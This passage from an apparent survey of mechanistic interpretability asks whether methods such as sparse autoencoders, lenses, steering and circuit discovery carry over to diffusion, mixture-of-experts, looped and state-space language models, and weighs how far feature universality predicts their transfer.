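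Dream's developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, so some of the SAEs' success on Dream may come from features that Qwen had already learned. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, which makes it the better test of whether SAEs work with a new training objective. The LLaDA results showed the same fall in prediction error.

When a model denoises text repeatedly, a latent active at one step may not be active at the next, a problem that does not come up in ordinary models. Wang and colleagues followed Dream's latents on 800 school mathematics problems under three rules for choosing which token to fix next. When the model fixed tokens in random order, it solved 8 per cent of the problems and its latents changed little between steps. When it fixed the tokens with the highest certainty first, it solved 56 or 59 per cent, depending on how certainty was measured.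 Under these two certainty-based rules, the latents at masked positions changed more at the beginning and settled quickly, but those in deep layers kept changing even after their token was fixed. Three rules are too few to establish that these changes cause better answers, but the changes do mean that a single reading of a token's latents can go out of date before the text is finished.

Finally, the researchers tested whether an SAE trained on Dream would still work after the model was instruction-tuned. It did almost as well as a new SAE in five of the six layers they tried. In layer 27 it raised the error much more than the new one, especially on replies to instructions. Steering had worked best in that layer in the original model, so anyone who reused the old SAE for steering would have trouble in the layer they would most want to use.

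### Mixture-of-experts models and hybrids

Mixture-of-experts models keep the transformer's attention and residual stream, so most methods can run on them unchanged, but the results are harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that changing an activation in one layer can make the routers in later layers choose different experts. The output may then change because of the information the researcher altered, because different neurons processed the text, or both.

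Repeating the intervention with every later router fixed to its original selections could separate the two. If most of the effect disappears, it came from routing. This is the same idea as holding normalisation fixed to identify entropy neurons. However, with routing fixed, the model may process activations with experts that its routers would never have selected for them.

The survey also points out that the many possible routes make circuits harder to search for. A layer has 28 possible combinations of experts if its router picks 2 of 8, and about 410 trillion if it picks 8 of 256. Each token uses only one combination per layer, but a circuit found on a few prompts may be missing experts that the same task uses on other prompts.

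These problems don't rule out causal tests, as Xu showed by removing attention heads from OLMoE. The problems matter more for the feed-forward computation, the focus of two recent papers. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examines interpretation at the level of whole experts, and *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) examines how mixture-of-experts models store features.

The evidence is more encouraging for hybrids with linear attention. Ognev and colleagues attached a hybrid to a dictionary trained only on ordinary transformers, and Zeng and colleagues traced retrieval by swapping activations between prompts. The RWKV results are also relevant because RWKV uses linear attention throughout. The clearest warning is still that removing an important block may do no visible damage.

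### Looped transformers and reasoning without words

A looped transformer passes its activations through the same group of layers several times before it predicts a token. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work in which a shallow looped transformer nearly matched an ordinary one of the same total depth, counting repeated layers, on arithmetic and reasoning. The extra passes may do work that another model would do in separate layers or write out as text. If so, researchers would like to read the intermediate results of those passes.

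*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports an attempt to do this with Huginn, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters. Its last few layers, called the coda, turn the result of the loop into a prediction. The researchers read the activations with the logit lens and with a coda lens, which first runs them through the coda. They used 100 arithmetic questions, whose intermediate results should be numbers.

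How readable the model appeared depended on both the lens and the block of the loop. After one block, the logit lens returned fragments such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens returned 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 from the same activations. But the coda lens was not consistently better, because in another case the logit lens still returned mostly numbers.

Paulo and colleagues' explanation for the lens suggests why. The lens works well if every layer moves the residual stream closer to a form that the final matrix can decode. In a loop, a block's output often goes to the next block or back to the beginning, so it can be in whatever form those layers use. The coda lens has a different weakness. It adds computation, so the numbers it returns may come partly from the coda itself, and a model given an arithmetic question is likely to produce numbers in any case. To check, one could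 give the coda activations from a different arithmetic question and see whether the numbers change accordingly.

A researcher using only the logit lens might have concluded that this block contained nothing about the calculation. Later work, including *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (2026), also examines how the choice of readout affects such conclusions. *Inside the Loop* (2026) instead studies looped transformers on following a permutation, a small task with a known solution, much as earlier researchers used modular addition.

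Other models also reason in continuous vectors, which replace some or all of the written steps a reasoning model would normally produce. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) addresses the difficulty this creates for interpretation. Probes and steering should be the easiest methods to adapt because they need only activations and labelled examples. A lens can always list the words nearest to a vector, but the vector may not represent any word.

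Patching also requires knowing which positions in two runs correspond. Researchers know this when they swap one name for another in a prompt. But two runs of a model that reasons in vectors might carry out the same step at different points, with no text to show where. A failed patch could then mean either that the vector is irrelevant or that the researcher put it in the wrong place.

### Results by method and architecture

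| Method | Architecture | Change needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering through the residual stream | Mamba, RWKV | None | Works, with somewhat smaller effects than in transformers |
| Steering through the state | Mamba, RWKV | Average the states instead of the residual stream | Works, but adds little to ordinary steering |
| Tuned lens | Mamba, RWKV | None | Improves with depth, but early Mamba layers return the input word |
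| Probes for correct answers | Mamba | None | Slightly better than in the matched transformer |
| Anomaly detection | Mamba | None | Slightly worse on average, and clearly worse on some tasks |
| Locating facts | Mamba | Test Mamba's own components | Same token positions as in transformers, but less division of labour |
| Editing facts | Mamba | Choose a different matrix | Works in early and middle layers |
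| Attention knock-out | Mamba | Block a token for all later tokens | Only a partial substitute |
| Circuit search | Mamba | Use layers instead of heads, and score each position | Finds a small circuit that is mostly unexplained |
| Relevance propagation | Mamba, for text and images | Three new rules | Nearly useless without the state rule, and better than the alternatives with all three |
| SAEs | Dream, LLaDA | Choose masked or visible positions, and steer at every step | Works, but the usual error test is harder to interpret |
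| Shared dictionary | Qwen3.5 hybrid | Train a new encoder and decoder | 97 per cent of a dedicated SAE's quality |
| Activation patching | Mixture-of-experts transformers | Account for changes in routing | Runs, but the cause of an effect can be ambiguous |
| Logit lens | Huginn | Compare it with a lens that includes the coda | Unreliable, with results that depend on the block |

All the architectures in the table keep the residual stream. Mamba's language models, RWKV, the hybrid, the mixture-of-experts transformers and Huginn also use text tokens and are trained to predict the next one, although Huginn's passes through its loop produce no text. Dream and LLaDA use text tokens but are trained to fill in masked ones. Only the image version of Mamba uses neither text tokens nor next-token prediction.

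## How far recurrence predicts that methods will keep working

Direct tests of a method can cover only architectures that exist. To predict whether it will work on one that nobody has built, researchers have to reason from what known networks have in common. Written out in full, the hopeful version of that reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Similar features and circuits recur across the architectures that researchers have studied.
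2. Whatever recurs across those architectures will also recur in future ones.
3. Interpretability methods work because of the features and circuits that recur.
4. Therefore, the methods will work on future architectures.

The conclusion follows only if "because of" in the third premise means that recurring features are enough for a method to work. If they are only necessary, the method could still fail on a new architecture that has all of them.

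### Do features and circuits recur?

Some features and circuits clearly recur across networks, including induction heads, curve detectors and many SAE latents. Most individual neurons do not, and the circuits for naming an indirect object seem to differ between models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, takes the stricter view that universality has been confirmed only in toy models and for specific tasks. This understates the evidence for induction heads, which researchers have found in a transformer with 13 billion parameters, but it is a fair judgement of the general hypothesis of universality.

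Recurrence may also be weakest in the layers that safety researchers most want to understand. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used CKA, which compares the overall geometry of two layers, to measure how similar language models are before and after the depth at which they reach a decision. Similarity fell from 0.875 before that depth to 0.274 after it, mostly within a narrow band of layers. The paper infers that findings about how models process their input, such as induction and factual recall, should generalise across architectures, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably will not.

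These scores are weak evidence about circuits, and the paper's own causal test shows that geometry can miss large differences between models. In models with ordinary multi-head attention, intervening on the most influential head changed 43 to 63 per cent of the answers. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share their keys and values, it changed 20 per cent. Both designs are transformers, so even a modest change to attention may limit what studying individual heads can tell us about newer models.

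"Recur" can also mean two different things within the same argument. The evidence is strongest that algorithms recur, but many methods depend on how a network implements the algorithm. Mamba, for example, performs induction without the attention pattern that the usual test detects.

### From known architectures to future ones

The second premise generalises from a sample to a population. Trott treats each model as a combination of an architecture, a set of starting parameters and a dataset, and asks what a representative sample of these combinations would look like. There are no clear principles for choosing such a sample. He mentions a similar problem in cognitive science, where researchers drew conclusions about the human mind from samples of mostly English speakers in Western, industrialised countries.

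Predictions about future architectures are even harder to make, because nobody can sample those architectures yet. To predict that a feature will recur in them, we need some idea of what caused it to recur before and a reason to think that cause will persist.

An illustrative calculation shows how much one match can reveal about the cause. Suppose there are only two possible explanations. Either the data fix the features (*D*), or the parts that the architectures share, such as the residual stream, fix them (*S*). Start with even odds. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of *D* after a match:

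$$P(D\mid \text{match})=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(\text{match}\mid D)\,P(D)+P(\text{match}\mid S)\,P(S)}$$

If two models both have a residual stream, both explanations predict a match. Suppose the probability of a match is 0.9 under *D* and 0.8 under *S*. If one model lacks the shared parts, suppose it is 0.8 under *D* and 0.2 under *S*.

| Observation | Probability under *D* | Probability under *S* | *D* afterwards |
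|---|---|---|---|
| Match between two residual-stream models | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Match with a model that lacks the shared parts | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| No match with a model that lacks the shared parts | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

A match between two residual-stream models multiplies the odds in favour of *D* by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, while a match with a model that lacks the shared parts multiplies them by 4. It would take twelve independent matches of the weaker kind to have the same effect as one of the stronger kind. These inputs are invented, but the contrast does not depend on their exact values.

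The match between Pythia and Mamba is the weaker kind of evidence because both models have a residual stream, which could be the cause. Curve detectors in vision models are closer to the stronger kind, since they appear in networks with and without a residual stream. But Olah and colleagues showed them only in convolutional networks, so convolution could still be the cause.

Even if training data determine which features a model learns, a new architecture will learn the old features only if its training data are similar enough. Sharkey and colleagues expect future frontier models to handle several kinds of input by default, not just text, so the data may change along with the architecture.

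### How many independent models there are

Repeated matches help less if the models are closely related. Suppose researchers test *n* models, and the results for any two of them have a correlation of ρ. If each result has a variance of σ², the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)$$

The average of *n*<sub>eff</sub> independent results would have a variance of σ²/*n*<sub>eff</sub>. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that the sample is worth:

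$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten models whose results correlate at 0.8, for example, provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent models, since 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8) is about 1.2. Adding more models with the same correlation hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1.25. Two models that correlate at only 0.2 provide as much evidence as about 1.7 independent models, which is more than the first ten provide together.

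Nobody has measured this correlation for interpretability results, so 0.8 is an assumption. The true figure might be high because many of the language models in these studies share training data, use a residual stream and are trained to predict the next token, and some also share a tokenizer.

Ten independent matches between residual-stream models would raise the probability of *D* from 0.50 to 0.76. If those ten count as only 1.2 independent matches, roughly combining the two calculations gives a probability of about 0.54. A long list of models that all contain a feature can therefore be much weaker evidence than it appears.

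### Selection effects

The formula for independent models assumes that the sample's only flaw is repetition. The sample may also be biased towards matches because of how researchers choose what to study.

Researchers often search for circuits they already know, as Xu did by screening models for familiar types of attention head. They also tend to choose tasks that are simple to define and analyse, a habit Sharkey and colleagues call "streetlight interpretability". Sharkey and colleagues report that attempts to explain arbitrary circuits have been less successful. Simple tasks may have fewer good solutions, in which case circuits for them will recur more often than circuits in general.

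Software limits which models researchers compare. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, compares six model families chosen to span the architectural variation that the TransformerLens library supports, and all six are transformers. Reviews can limit the range further. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) includes work on transformers and closely related designs but excludes "unrelated neural architectures". This is a reasonable way to keep a review focused, but the papers it collects cannot show whether universality extends to the architectures it leaves out.

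Publication may add further bias. Suppose ten teams each look for a circuit in a different architecture, and five find it. If all five successes are published but only one of the failures is, readers will see five matches out of six. The field does publish failures. Gurnee and colleagues reported that 95 to 99 per cent of neurons had no close counterpart, and Xu emphasised how much circuits differ. But a failed search is harder to write up than a successful one, because the team may not know whether the circuit is absent or the method missed it.

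Developers also select the architectures. They usually build alternatives to compete with transformers at predicting text, often on the same data, and they may abandon a design that predicts badly before anyone studies its internals. In the comparison of seven small architectures on associative recall, two failed to learn the task. If developers tend to drop designs that fail at recall, most of the remaining designs will be able to perform it, even if neural networks in general have no tendency to develop it.

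This last bias weakens the claim that networks naturally converge, but it matters less for forecasts. Developers will probably apply the same filter to future language models, so the models they keep should also be able to perform recall. But the filter selects only for this ability, so the next architecture may perform recall in a way that existing tests cannot detect.

### Do methods depend on what recurs?

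If recurring features were enough for a method to work, no method would fail on models that share them. If they were necessary, no method would work on models that differ. There are counterexamples to both:

| | Method works | Method fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Features or circuits recur** | SAEs find many matching latents in Pythia and Mamba | Matching neurons finds almost nothing in common between the same two models |
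| **Features, latents or circuits differ** | SAEs with different latents each reconstruct their model, and circuit discovery runs on families whose circuits differ | No clear case |

The top right cell shows that recurrence is not sufficient for a method to keep working. Neuron matching correctly finds that the neurons do not correspond, but it fails as a way to find shared features because it misses the ones that are there.

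The bottom right cell is empty because when a method fails, it is seldom clear whether the familiar features were present. For instance, when the logit lens returns meaningless words from a looped transformer, the model may lack the intermediate results or may hold them in a form the lens cannot read.

The examples in the bottom left cell suggest that recurrence is not necessary either, but each has a weakness. Two SAEs trained on one model differ only in their latents, so comparing them does not show what happens when two models have different features.

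The CircuitKIT comparison ran one circuit-discovery algorithm on GPT-2 small, Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi-2, with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. These families differ in how they represent position and how they arrange their attention and feed-forward parts. On two tasks, indirect object identification and comparing years, each run took 86 to 366 seconds and needed no family-specific tuning. Because a completed run can still return a wrong circuit, the toolkit also tests each circuit by patching and removing components, compares it with random circuits, and checks whether it changes when the examples are resampled.

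The circuits may also differ less than they seem to. Besides their main experiment on copying, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in five Pythia models. The circuits again looked different, but the connections shared by most of them recovered nearly all of the accuracy in every model.

Networks trained on group composition are a cleaner example because mathematics determines which features are possible. Chughtai and colleagues analysed 56 of these networks. In all of them, the same procedure identified which sets of matrices each network used, and deleting those sets from the activations raised the prediction error. The procedure therefore worked even though the features varied between networks.

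Even these networks were alike in storing the matrices in a form that a linear analysis could detect. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that the resulting explanation and the rival one based on cosets were both incomplete, and offered a broader one that covers them. A procedure can therefore pass its causal tests on every network and still give researchers only part of the explanation.

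### A better premise

These cases suggest replacing the third premise with the claim that a method works on a new architecture if its assumptions hold there. Examples are the SAE's assumption about sparse directions and the logit lens's assumption that middle layers are already decodable.

Neither assumption is about curve detectors, induction or any other particular feature, so recurrence is only indirect evidence for either assumption. A researcher can often test an assumption directly on a new model without first finding out which features the model contains.

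*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes, based on experiments with a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70M, that copies of a model trained from different random seeds learn the same features apart from a rotation of the residual stream. If so, tools that work on activations, such as SAEs, probes and steering vectors, should transfer between copies better than tools that work on weights, once researchers have corrected for the rotation.

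A steering vector from a model trained with one random seed could work in a model trained with another after a rotation, whereas a list of important weights would be harder to translate. This prediction applies more to trained artefacts than to procedures, because a procedure that edits weights can still carry over, as fact editing did from transformers to Mamba once researchers had chosen a suitable matrix. A rotation cannot relate two models whose residual streams have different widths, so comparisons between architectures will often need a more general map.

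Even if a method's assumptions hold on a new architecture, it will be no more reliable there than it was on the old one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that steering vectors often work less well on tasks that are related to, but different from, the ones used to create them. This happens without warning, even within a single model. Sharkey and colleagues add that interpretability has so far produced few tools that developers use to make state-of-the-art systems safer. Many methods therefore have only limited success to carry over, even when features and circuits recur.

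### What each position implies for research

Researchers disagree about how much interpretability work depends on universality, and their positions favour different kinds of research. If the strong form of universality is true, detailed findings are very valuable. Olah and colleagues imagined a periodic table of features, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that software could automatically look up circuits in a table when someone interprets a new model. Researchers could then reuse what they learned from studying a circuit by hand in every later model that contains it.

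Researchers with such a table would still need procedures for recognising its entries in a new network, since even induction was easy to miss in Mamba.

Chughtai and colleagues point out that a periodic table could survive as a list of options even if strong universality is false. For reorderings of five objects, there are six non-trivial basic sets of matrices. Networks most often used two of these sets and never used the largest. The list doesn't predict exactly which sets a network will use, but it reduces an open-ended search to six checks, which a procedure can then carry out on each network. Nobody has a complete list of options for language, however.

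If circuits differ from model to model, both Gurnee and Chughtai favour automated methods. Gurnee and colleagues would still give priority to components that recur, because these are likely to be more fundamental. According to Xu, if the differences found in models with about a billion active parameters persist at 70 billion and above, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Mistral Large, Claude or GPT-4, and each model would need its own screening. Xu also allows that there may be regularities within a class of models, such as all mixture-of-experts models, which researchers could use to decide where to start looking.

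Studying each new model still takes a lot of computation, even with automation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that training cross-layer transcoders, a relative of SAEs that makes circuits easier to trace, can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion parameters. If nothing trained on one model helps with the next, researchers have to repeat this work for every model. Avoiding that repetition is the best argument for investing in artefacts that can be translated between models, such as a shared dictionary to which new models can be attached.

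Other tools don't require models to share features. Some researchers fine-tune a language model to explain another model's activations in words, and they have to build a new explainer for each model. According to the same survey, they usually start from a copy of the model they want to explain, which tends to work better than starting from a different one. It is less clear whether such tools are worth building, because in one comparison they did not help automated investigators predict a model's behaviour any better than transcripts alone.

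If each network had its own procedure for the same task, researchers would have to repeat their analysis for every model, but no single network would be harder to analyse. Sawant and Krejčí take the most pessimistic view of this scenario. They argue that identifying circuits would become combinatorially unsolvable, leaving efforts to understand language models "practically doomed to failure". But the work would grow only in proportion to the number of models. That could still be impractical if each explanation takes a team months, and automated discovery only finds the components without explaining them. Their argument therefore counts against relying on detailed manual findings, but not against interpretability as a whole.

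Repeating the interpretability work on each model would also be manageable if only a few models mattered. Olah and colleagues would then focus on the socially important ones. Strad, who writes introductory posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests choosing the models most capable of large-scale misalignment.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend studying more kinds of model and looking for approaches that apply to all of them, and they do not make the field's future depend on universality. *Understanding AI from the Inside* ties methods more closely to universality. It says that insights and the methods derived from them should transfer more readily if strong universality holds, but warns that otherwise even a complete understanding of one model may not generalise. That warning is sound for findings but seems too pessimistic for methods, since the same survey lists several that researchers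 have adapted to Mamba and RWKV with varying success.

The table shows what each position implies for the three kinds of investment. Most entries are inferences from the authors' reasons, not their own recommendations.

| Position | Findings | Artefacts | Procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic table (Olah and colleagues) | Catalogue features and circuits in detail | Label a dictionary once and translate it for each new model | Develop ways to recognise known entries |
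| Weak universality (Chughtai and colleagues) | Look for shared principles and lists of options | Expect to refit them | Develop ways to identify which options a model uses |
| Circuits differ between models (Gurnee and colleagues) | Study mainly what recurs | Expect to rebuild them for each model | Make automated methods the main investment |
| Interpretability fails without universality (Sawant and Krejčí) | Test universality before relying on them | Worth little if universality is false | Worth little if universality is false |
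| Transfer is an open question (Sharkey and colleagues) | Check them in several model families | Test them outside the original family | Develop them on several architectures from the start |

Procedures are useful in every row except the fourth, and the reasoning behind that row is weak. The value of findings varies much more, but findings can help test procedures even if they don't recur in advanced models. To test a procedure, researchers need cases where they already know the answer, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests building benchmarks from toy models with known mechanisms. When a new architecture appears, researchers could train a small version of it on modular addition or associative recall, where they know the main possible solutions, and check whether the procedure identifies the one the model learned.
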